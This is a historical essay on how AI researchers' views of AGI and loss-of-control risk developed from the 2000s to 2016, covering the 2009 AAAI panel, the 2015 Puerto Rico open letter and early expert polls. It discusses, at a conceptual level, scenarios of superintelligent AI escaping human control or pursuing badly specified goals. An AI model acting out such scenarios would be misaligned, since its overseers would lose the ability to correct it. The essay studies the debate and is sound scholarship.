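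Their article also appeared in *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, so the subject was not taboo there. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts how its writer co-organized a workshop on building human-level AI in the 2000s at NeurIPS, one of machine learning's main conferences. Human-level AI was a minority interest, but researchers could discuss it openly.

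### What DeepMind's founders remember

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. In a 2023 profile, Legg told TIME that he used to raise AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Google DeepMind's podcast introduces him as someone who discussed AGI when it was, in his words, "the lunatic fringe".

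Hassabis remembers indifference more than ridicule. He told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), that when DeepMind started "still nobody was working on it, really", and told Fortune that nobody was talking about AI. According to McDowell (2026), he also recalled that investors were "quite confused" by his plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He stalled just before saying "AGI" in a talk in August 2010, according to a magazine profile reposted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The writer took this as a sign of how bold the ambition was, but also described him as nervous before he began.

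Both men were recalling these events years later, after DeepMind had succeeded, and both benefit from the story that they were right when almost everyone else was wrong. Hassabis also exaggerates, since by 2010 AI was in use across science and industry and the AGI conferences had begun. The confused investors he describes were not machine learning researchers.

Legg had publicly given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. His most specific memory is that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, thought this timeline was "pretty crazy". But someone could have rejected the forecast after considering the evidence and still been willing to discuss AGI.

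### The record of failed forecasts

Researchers in 2010 had good reason to distrust forecasts of human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 predictions, made from 1950 onward, of when it would arrive. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

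A cynical explanation for that pattern is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" seems to be working on something important but is unlikely to be proved wrong during her career. If so, researchers sometimes had an incentive to be optimistic about AGI, whereas the stigma explanation assumes that optimism hurt their reputations.

The paper's most famous finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than whether an expert had made it. Several people, including Good and Moravec, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

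Armstrong also split the forecasters by specialty. Among those who worked specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% more than 75 years ahead, compared with 27% and 23% among other AI researchers. The data were very sparse, but one would expect this gap if optimists were more likely to specialize in AGI. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that such selection could shift a group's median forecast by around two decades. It was reasonable for mainstream researchers to discount the AGI community's timelines for this reason.

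A simple calculation shows how much the early failures should have changed people's minds. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought AGI was equally likely to be easy or hard. She gave it a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years if it was easy, and a 5% chance if it was hard. When 1976 came without AGI, she should have lowered her probability that it was easy from 50% to just under 10%, even if she knew nothing about her colleagues' opinions.

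But the record supports uncertainty more than confidence that AGI was far off. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should greatly widen their uncertainty about any predicted date. By 2012 only forecasts of early arrival could have failed, because nobody could yet check a prediction for 2100. At least one narrower forecast also proved correct. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) recounts that Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and predicted that a program would surpass expert human players.

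The failed forecasts also bear on only one premise of the argument for AI risk, that AGI is feasible within a relevant time. They provide almost no evidence about whether an AGI would have the goals its designers intended, or whether people could correct it if it did not.

Some of the notorious failed forecasts were not real forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The same article said that a Stanford robot could travel about the moon for months unaided, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Researchers who learned to distrust AGI from such stories were relying partly on inaccurate reports.

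The field was already ignoring outside critics before the winters, while it was still optimistic, so the winters did not create that habit. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI researchers' methods. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, but the AI community hardly responded, and often misrepresented him when it did.

### Stigma or learning?

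If stigma kept researchers quiet, we would expect some of them to have avoided the topic while privately thinking it important. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) comes closest to providing evidence of this. He thinks the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI during its first sixty years, which would mean that many more people cared about it than worked on it. But he also concludes that the goal is very hard. A biologist may enter her field hoping to cure cancer and then spend her career on one enzyme, and AI researchers may likewise have worked on narrower problems because of the difficulty rather than the stigma.

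Anonymous surveys or private letters from the 1980s and 1990s would be better evidence. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts' AI timelines between 1972 and 2005, and later surveys of researchers' forecasts cannot show what people privately thought when AI's reputation was at its lowest.

Besides Nilsson, the founders John McCarthy, Patrick Winston and Minsky regretted the retreat from human-level AI. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky complained at a mathematics meeting that the field was neglecting its deepest long-range goals. These men were too eminent for the subject to hurt their careers, so their openness is consistent with younger researchers keeping quiet out of fear for their own. But they belonged to the generation that had set the original goal, and may have cared about it more.

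The unreliability of past forecasts should also have made people wary of confident claims that human-level AI was far off, as well as claims that it was near. Someone who recognized this could reasonably have refused to name a date, or thought Legg's was too early. But she would have had little reason to call a 50% chance by 2028 crazy, since a widely spread forecast could easily have had its midpoint there. If Legg remembers their reactions correctly, Hinton and Bengio were more confident than the record justified, but that doesn't show they got their confidence from their colleagues.

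After the failed forecasts, researchers had reason not to predict when AGI would arrive, but they could still ask what would happen if it did. AAAI did so in 2009, when it convened a panel on AI's long-term future.

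## The 2009 AAAI panel on long-term AI futures

The panel produced the field's first official statement on whether people might lose control of advanced AI. AAAI is the oldest scientific society in AI. Its president at the time, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.

Grosz and Stone (2018), both members of the panel, write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz intended it largely as a reflection within the field, but he also wanted to answer people outside it. He said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", given how loudly technologists and worried members of the public were talking about intelligent machines. He compared the technologists'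 ideas to the Rapture. A panel set up partly to answer outsiders might well become defensive, as Russell thought the field had, but a president who took the outsiders seriously would also have had reason to set one up.

AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might match or surpass human abilities, and to review and respond to concerns about loss of control. It pointed in particular to Good and to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1965 Good had proposed that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". Vinge had popularized the "singularity", a moment when machines smarter than people would bring such rapid change that the human era would end.

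The panel had 25 members, including the co-chairs. Several were prominent in machine learning, among them Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Thomas Dietterich. Neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky was a member. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led a subgroup on the pace of AI, public concerns and human control. Milind Tambe led another on disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz led a third on ethics and law.

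The members talked by email and phone for several months. Nineteen of them then met in private on February 21–22, 2009, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Biologists had met there in 1975, after halting some experiments on recombinant DNA, and their meeting led to safety guidelines. The co-chairs liked the parallel, but said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting".

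### The interim report

In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman (2009) published an interim report of a few pages, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Only part of it concerns the long term. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It also wanted to draw attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

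The panel left the subject open, and its members shared a sense that research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex systems would be valuable because it could reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and of the different forms one might take. Horvitz and Selman expected such technical work to clarify how likely and how dangerous each form was. The panel also discussed enabling machines to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, which would help people notice when a system was pursuing the wrong goal.

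These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the reassurance. If the panel could not yet say exactly what an intelligence explosion was, it is unclear how it knew one was unlikely. Perhaps the members who wanted a definition were not the ones who felt comfortable. Or some members may have thought that every version required far better AI than anyone knew how to build, and so could call them all unlikely without defining each one.

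That second answer works only for a limited period, and Horvitz and Selman gave neither a period nor a probability. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, as Carlsmith first did, could call it unlikely and still be alarmed. Readers could not tell whether the panel's "low likelihood" meant a chance like that or one in a million.

### The missing rationale

In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman describe the field's progress as "relatively graceful" and say that AI scientists openly call its pace somewhat disappointing. This is the closest the report comes to answering a premise of the argument for AI risk, in this case that AGI is feasible within a relevant time. But they were explaining why AI researchers did not face the kind of emergency that biologists had faced in 1975, and did not present slow progress as the reason for the panel's skepticism. They also noted that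 the use of AI in real applications was accelerating.

The panel did, however, review earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, along with efforts to develop principles for controlling autonomous systems, some of which Horvitz and Selman likened to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. These researchers had therefore looked at the case for concern, though perhaps not in its strongest form. In describing the worry, Horvitz and Selman mention the futurist Ray Kurzweil, science fiction, and popular novels and films. They do not mention Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor who had argued in a 2008 paper that advanced AI systems would converge on certain potentially dangerous goals, an early version of instrumental convergence. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* credits that paper with helping to launch the field of machine ethics.

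The panel's promised rationale seems never to have appeared. An interim report can reasonably leave the arguments for later, and according to the interim version, the final report "has not yet been issued". The New York Times expected the final report by the end of 2009, but the interim version still included that statement when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted it in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays. In 2018, Grosz and Stone still referred readers to AAAI's web page for the panel's findings. In 2026 the page had the chairs' report, slides from a 2009 briefing and a link to the newspaper story, but no final report. A later presidential panel did publish its full report (AAAI 2025), which includes a chapter on AGI.

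The panel may have had good reasons that nobody wrote up. Its members were busy volunteers, and Horvitz soon had plans for a larger study. Still, months of discussion among 25 experts should have produced some arguments worth printing, and if the panel had found a flaw in the case for concern, it could easily have reassured the public by publishing it. The absence of any such argument is some evidence that the panel's comfort rested on a shared impression, but the evidence is weak because unfinished reports are common.

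The omission also created the conditions for an information cascade, because eminent researchers had published a verdict with almost no reasons, and colleagues who trusted it could not check how they had reached it. But there is no record of how many researchers relied on the panel or had even heard of it. One person who tried to find the report for a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where many concerned researchers wrote, remembered it only vaguely, as a conference report and the only comment on AI risk from mainstream AI.

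Itamar Arel, an AGI researcher who had worked with Adams on mapping the field's landscape, wrote a reply that appeared with the 2012 reprint. He thought the report reflected disappointment and frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove a historic mistake. Explaining the panel's view by its mood comes close to Bulverism, although the panel had given critics few reasons to rebut. Vinge's reply was friendlier. He agreed that collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought that no one needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, since more and more people would get involved over time.

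Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, objected to the panel's reassurance but allowed that people might well keep control of intelligent machines. He feared instead that the machines would serve their owners at everyone else's expense, through mass unemployment, robot armies loyal to dictators and a widening gap in intelligence between rich and poor. A critic of the panel could therefore share its skepticism about loss of control.

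### McAllester's reply

The LessWrong user who had been looking for the report emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale. McAllester answered that many people had supported the wording, but he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, meaning a computer that repeatedly builds a better version of itself. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." McAllester gave no rationale for the comfort in his reply, which the user posted with his permission.

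McAllester had made his view public before the interim report came out, so his disagreement with the panel's public position is not a clear case of pluralistic ignorance. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with him in *The Singularity*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated July 31, 2009. McAllester would not commit to a date for the singularity, but said that it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Fortnow disagreed because he thought people can think in ways computers never will. Several commenters criticized Fortnow, and one likened him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could synthesize organic compounds. At least on that blog, a computer scientist could discuss the singularity openly and be criticized for doubting it.

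That November, McAllester told a Pittsburgh newspaper that self-improving machines were inevitable and would create an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He put the chance of a singularity at 10% within 25 years and 90% within 75. The 10% figure is arguably compatible with the panel's "low likelihood", but the 90% figure is not. Horvitz and Selman named no period, so their wording could fit both McAllester's expectations for the next two decades and the view that a singularity would never come.

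McAllester's openness suggests that he wasn't herding to protect his reputation, though as an AAAI fellow and his institute's chief academic officer he had less to lose than a junior researcher. But in a blog post that Slate Star Codex quotes, he wrote that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". He preferred the attitude of McCarthy, who told him that human-level AI would arrive in five to five hundred years.

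The interim report's main problem is that its summary didn't mention that McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, was among the dissenters. "Overall skepticism" was probably a fair description of 25 people's views, even if one or several disagreed. But a researcher who relied on the summary would have overestimated how far the panel's members agreed, and McAllester's opinion was one of the most relevant on this topic. The panel had also briefed the public in July at IJCAI, a major AI conference. The program entry for that session, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists Tambe and Waltz among the speakers but not McAllester, possibly because of scheduling.

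Members later described the panel's mood differently. Grosz's slides for a 2015 talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control among the panel's findings. The subject had become much more prominent by then, which may have colored her summary. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides about how opinion had since changed, Selman recalled a general feeling that warnings from outside AI were alarmist. If members discounted the warnings because they came from outsiders, that would support the herding charge, but the more extravagant predictions of the time deserved to be discounted no matter who made them.

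The discussion did affect at least one prominent skeptic. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and thinking that the predictions of Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a software pioneer who feared intelligent machines, were far off. He left wanting to be more outspoken about "these issues", especially the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting. He did not say that a singularity now seemed more likely. His case suggests that researchers who discussed the subject could find more to worry about than they had expected, though he worried most about privacy.

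### Horvitz's open question

Horvitz's own views were less settled than those in the report he had co-written. In one interview he dismissed the idea that a virtual receptionist like the one he had built could lead to something that takes over the world. According to the interviewer, he compared this to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. When asked whether he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, there had been a mix of views, and "I have mixed feelings myself."

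By 2014 Horvitz was treating loss of control as a subject for research. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo, set out the aims of a new program at Stanford and proposed that a panel assess AI's influence on society every five years for at least a century. Loss of control was one of the eighteen topics it suggested. Horvitz asked whether a superintelligence could come to act against human wishes, how that could happen, and what people could do beforehand to make it less likely. He thought that studies might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or might guide efforts to prevent them.

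The memo credits the AAAI panel with earlier work on legal liability, criminal uses of AI and the safe behavior of autonomous systems. Its passage on loss of control does not mention the panel's skepticism. Horvitz may have wanted to invite scholars of every opinion, but he evidently did not think his own panel had answered the question of loss of control.

He had not become an alarmist, either. His memo warned that anxiety about machines taking control could slow or shut down valuable research. He wrote that people were already dying because of delays in putting useful AI into hospitals and cars, and that such missed opportunities would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. Horvitz could have reached that judgment without following his colleagues. The program began in December 2014, and its first report, published in 2016, was the one in which Russell thought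 the field was uniting to defend itself.

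## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference and open letter

From January 2 to 5, 2015, about 80 people met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. They produced an open letter, which Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others later signed. Six years earlier, the AAAI panel had been skeptical that people would lose control of AI. Selman, Mitchell and Dietterich, who had sat on that panel, attended the conference, and Horvitz helped organize it. Such quick agreement could mean that many AI researchers had been worried for years without saying so.

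### Who met and what they discussed

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and four others had founded in 2014 to reduce threats to humanity's survival, organized the conference. According to its conference page, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to bring leading builders of AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify promising research. An entry from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) at Oxford confirms that attendance was by invitation, but the conference page gives no criteria for choosing the invitees.

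The guests were not a representative sample of AI researchers. Of the 79 people named under the group photograph, at least 19 worked for or had founded one of four organizations concerned with human extinction: the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) also gives biographies of economists, philosophers, investors and Google's general counsel. But some guests were eminent in AI, including the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI, DeepMind's three founders, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, a method by which programs learn from rewards.

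Of the four main sessions, one dealt with jobs and another with law. A third covered how and when people would create human-level AI, with talks by Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious. The speakers at the fourth, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", were Bostrom, Selman, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla. Vinge and Yudkowsky, whom AAAI had left off its panel, took part in the discussion.

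The organizers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's talk or statements without permission, so anyone who had kept quiet about AI risk for fear of ridicule could speak more safely there. Because of these rules, outsiders have little record of who argued what, apart from the slides that speakers agreed to release.

### What the signers endorsed

The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is four paragraphs long. The signers wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that it might help end disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They referred to "potential pitfalls" but did not mention extinction, superintelligence or human-level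 AI. A researcher who worried only about near-term failures, such as a driverless car misreading a stop sign, could have agreed with every sentence.

The research priorities paper attached to the open letter discussed superintelligence in a passage quoted by GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). According to the passage, past and current projects had highlighted research on superintelligent machines and an intelligence explosion as potentially valuable for keeping control of AI in the long term. The passage quoted the AAAI panel's skepticism, then Horvitz's questions about loss of control from his Stanford memo, and suggested that researchers could extend or critique the work of groups such as MIRI. The paper took no position on whether a catastrophe was likely, so a reader could accept all of it without believing that one was.

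The number of signatures grew quickly. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated January 11, reported signatures from over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. Three days later, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) referred to hundreds. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine* printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and eventually passed 8,000. The many signatories who were not AI researchers included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

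Several of the most prominent signers had not been in Puerto Rico. Hinton, Bengio, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, do not appear in the photograph or the biographies. People who signed after the launch could see who had signed before them, much as Banerjee's diners could see which restaurant was filling up. Some may have trusted those names instead of reading the letter closely, so thousands of signatures may represent far fewer independent judgments.

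### What Musk's money paid for

After the conference, Musk gave the institute $10 million for what Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, called a global program to keep AI beneficial to humanity. On July 1, the institute awarded about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 research teams. According to GiveWell, the institute had invited proposals on computer science topics including proving that a system meets its specification, preventing unwanted behavior in systems that do meet it, security against manipulation, and keeping a running system under human control. It had also invited work on liability law, autonomous weapons, privacy and the labor market.

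Bostrom received $1.5 million for a new center on AI strategy and policy, and MIRI received $300,000, together about a quarter of the first round. The program of a Future of Life Institute workshop (2017) lists other grant winners who worked on governance, ethics and education. Much of this research would have appealed to people who did not fear extinction.

The institute received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total. By MIRI's count, fewer than five people in the world had been working full-time on alignment in mid-2014. Hundreds of researchers are unlikely to have become alarmed within a year. Some probably had a long-standing interest that no funder would support, which fits Russell's remark to GiveWell in 2014 that mainstream funding was unlikely. Others may have noticed that work they were already doing, such as verifying software, now counted as AI safety.

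### The case for hidden concern

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director later that year, arrived in Puerto Rico expecting to answer objections. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he recalls finding instead "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". If the AI researchers there had studied the argument for AI risk and rejected it, we would expect them to have resisted, since experts rarely abandon a considered opinion in three days. Their quick agreement makes more sense if the conference ended a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which many of them already had some concern but did not know that their colleagues shared it.

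Russell similarly reported, in a quote on Slate Star Codex, that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Russell knew the field's senior members well, so this is better evidence of hidden concern than the signatures. But he named nobody and gave no number, and people talking to a colleague known for his worries may have emphasized their own.

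The institute held its next conference in 2017 at Asilomar in California. According to Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a well-received talk there on "breaking the taboo" described a postdoc who studied AI safety in secret so that his professor would not find out, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. If the story is accurate, each man misjudged the other as pluralistic ignorance predicts. However, the story is third-hand and concerns only two people. They were also hiding an interest in the research, which need not have included a fear of catastrophe.

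Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, attended that conference and thought it did a great job of creating "common knowledge" that everyone considered alignment research valuable, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was joking, but the same could have happened in Puerto Rico. When prestigious people applaud a cause in front of their colleagues, some of those colleagues may join in because it has become respectable. That would be herding toward concern, but to outsiders it would look much like researchers voicing concerns they had previously kept to themselves.

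### Other ways to read the signatures

The institute's account differed from Russell's. In its review of the year, *2015*, Conn (2015) wrote that "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety" before the conference, but that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. If so, most signers had little concern to hide. Arguments they had not properly heard before may have persuaded them, which would fit an information cascade or deference better than pluralistic ignorance. But the institute had an interest in making the change look large, and it could not have known what people had privately thought beforehand.

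An anonymous poll of the guests when they arrived and when they left would have helped to separate these possibilities. The institute's accounts of the conference report only signatures, which are hard to interpret because the letter was mildly worded. Suppose 20% of AI researchers feared a catastrophe, and 95% of them would sign such a letter if asked, as would 80% of other researchers. Then about 23% of the signers would fear a catastrophe, barely more than the 20% in the whole field. A letter that named human extinction would probably have attracted far fewer signatures, but it would have been better evidence because fewer unconcerned people would have signed it.

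Within weeks, some signers explained their views in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Selman, who had contributed to both the letter and the priorities paper, said the press had fixated on superintelligence and the researchers were trying to show that "it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should study the question. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, said the organizers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. She was alarmed that journalists had written about little except superintelligence.

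Selman also argued that a method that works in principle may fail in practice, because the difficulty can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so that even vastly greater resources bring only modest gains. He thought there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians. Both points challenge the first premise of the argument for AI risk, that AGI is feasible within a relevant time. He was closer to the concerned researchers on the second premise, and wanted research to ensure that a system given a high-level goal would not achieve it in some dramatically unexpected way.

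Later that month Popular Science published *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which Russell would criticize in *Human Compatible*. The reporter had interviewed LeCun, Bengio, and the co-founders of Vicarious, George and Scott Phoenix. All four signed the open letter. One of them said that researchers would be baffled if they could build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse in the near future. The reporter concluded from Phoenix's answer that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence, although both founders had gone to Puerto Rico. He disliked what he saw as a panic and framed the interviews accordingly, but nobody he spoke to seems to have thought the danger was near.

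In a fuller statement quoted by Slate Star Codex, LeCun said an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, but that people should still consider it, design precautions and set guidelines, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering became common. Etzioni was less accommodating. In May 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quoted him as calling the popular dystopian vision of AI wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". He later wrote an article denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat, and MIT Technology Review published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* in response.

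These signers were endorsing research on reliable AI and, in some cases, a small amount of work on a remote danger, not admitting a fear they had hidden. They are not a random sample, since reporters sought out well-known people and this reporter wanted to calm his readers. But they include some of the most influential researchers on the list. Anyone who counts their signatures as evidence of hidden alarm has to explain why they denied being alarmed.

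### GiveWell's assessment

GiveWell had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the argument for AI risk. It paused that work when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which its staff attended. By August 2015 it still did not know whether the signers of the open letter meant to support research on loss of control. If they did, GiveWell reasoned, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, GiveWell thought that signing without a public disclaimer showed a general lack of engagement with the question. That was also a reason for concern, because the people best placed to examine the risk might be failing to do so.

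This reasoning leaves out signers like Selman, who had thought about superintelligence and judged it a minor worry. He explained why in a magazine interview, and he signed the letter because he wanted reliable systems. His signature is not evidence that he supported the extinction argument or that he had failed to engage with it. GiveWell may not have seen the interview, and it did limit its inference to people who had made no such comment.

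GiveWell's other finding is more useful for testing the herding charge. It had searched fairly extensively for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, and had contacted senior computer scientists as part of that search. It found the arguments largely unconvincing and agreed with Russell that many missed the point. For example, critics discussed conscious machines driven by anger or resentment, when the concern was a system that faithfully pursued a badly specified goal. We would expect such replies if skeptics had not studied the argument. However, GiveWell called its report a shallow overview, and busy scientists may not have given an outside charity their best case.

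GiveWell was unsure about much of the argument, including when AGI would arrive, how quickly it might surpass people, and whether the first very capable systems would be agents that pursue goals. It concluded that the possible harm was large enough to justify preparing anyway, but that calls for regulation would be premature. Many skeptics could have accepted most of this position.

### Selman's explanation for the change

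Selman's slides from the conference are the best evidence of why opinion had shifted, because he had co-chaired the AAAI panel and compared the two moments directly. He reported that five years after the panel, sentiment had changed "among a good fraction of AI researchers" and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He attributed this to a series of events, chiefly that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years.

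Selman said progress in perception mattered so much because researchers had developed many techniques for reasoning, planning and search on the assumption that the system would be given a description of its surroundings. Robots could not really see or hear, and even Stanley, a driverless car that crossed the Nevada desert in 2005, had in his view driven "blind". He expected major advances once perception worked and researchers could combine it with methods developed over decades, though he doubted whether machines could yet handle common sense. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" refers to the table, but a program may not.

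On this account, researchers changed their minds because of new evidence about the first premise. Someone who had dismissed AI risk in 2009 because AGI seemed out of reach had good reason to reconsider when systems began to recognize images and speech, even if she had never cared what her colleagues thought. The timing also fits the prediction that views would change when systems improved. Selman did not mention a taboo, and the change he described could have happened without one.

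Selman's explanation is limited evidence because it is one man's impression of his field, and people may prefer to credit results rather than fashion when they explain why colleagues changed their minds. The social pressure also changed at about the same time as the results, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014 and famous people had begun to talk about it. Selman also noted that researchers had not anticipated the success of neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and that many had moved away from them. The field had therefore judged its own methods poorly, whether or not herding was the cause.

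Selman's slides are also in some tension with the interview he gave the following week. In the slides, he wrote that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI "and beyond" as approaching, but he told the magazine that superintelligence was not a big worry. He could consistently have thought that AI was advancing fast and that people would keep control of it. Someone who suspects that researchers hid their concern might take the slides as his private view, but he let the institute publish them, and he did not write in them that catastrophe was likely. He wrote that researchers had reached no consensus on what to do, and that adding safeguards to AI systems was more promising than restricting the underlying technology.

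### Alexander's list

In May 2015, Alexander published a list of eminent researchers who took AI risk or a coming singularity seriously. He was replying to the Marginal Revolution post in which Ramez Naam had quoted several skeptics as representing the field. Alexander included only people working in AI and machine learning who were either full professors at good universities with highly cited papers or very well-respected scientists in industry. They also had to have said firmly and more than once that a singularity might be near, that superintelligent AI posed an extreme risk, or both. Apart from Turing and Good, who were long dead, he profiled ten people, including Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro, Sutton and the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber.

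The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher was worried. Sutton, for example, had told the Puerto Rico conference that advanced AIs "will not be under our control" and that society needed mechanisms to make sure things worked out well.

The list is much weaker evidence of hidden concern, because Alexander selected people who had spoken publicly. Many had done so years earlier, and several had prospered. The entry for Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, does hint at stigma. He wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006, "at the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". He evidently expected disapproval but published the statement under his own name.

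Alexander included anyone who believed in a coming singularity, so his list also has people who were not afraid of it. Moravec, for example, expected robots to surpass humans by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Counting the names therefore overstates how many people thought AI might cause a catastrophe that people should try to prevent.

The list also cannot show how common such views were. Alexander searched for people who held them, with help from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, and did not count the equally eminent researchers who disagreed or had no opinion. He could have found ten names whether 2% or 40% of the field's leaders were worried. Naam's list of skeptics had the same defect. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) recommended Alexander's article and repeated its selection rule, but still concluded that there was less controversy than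 one might expect.

She took that conclusion from Alexander, who thought the two camps mostly agreed. Both believed that human-level AI was not close, that banning AI research would be foolish, and that a few bright people should start on the preliminary problems. In his view, they differed mainly over how soon to prepare, which depended on whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to react. He also saw little evidence that most researchers with opinions understood that possibility. If the camps were as close as he thought, skeptics could sign the Puerto Rico letter without changing their minds or revealing a secret. Measuring how many researchers were worried would require asking the same questions of people chosen without regard to their answers.

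## Disputed polls of AI experts, 2011 to 2016

Those who allege herding assume that most experts dismissed AI risk, but for decades hardly anyone asked them. One exception was a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, which included a question on whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

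Three more polls of AI experts followed between 2011 and 2016, before the first large surveys of machine learning researchers. All three had small or unusual samples, and people on both sides of the debate over AI risk drew stronger conclusions than the answers supported.

### Kruel's emailed interviews

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, wrote to researchers to find out how aware academics were of AI risk. He published their replies from 2011 to 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020). He asked by what year they would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to the development of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked how likely human extinction was if someone built a self-modifying AI that was not provably safe.

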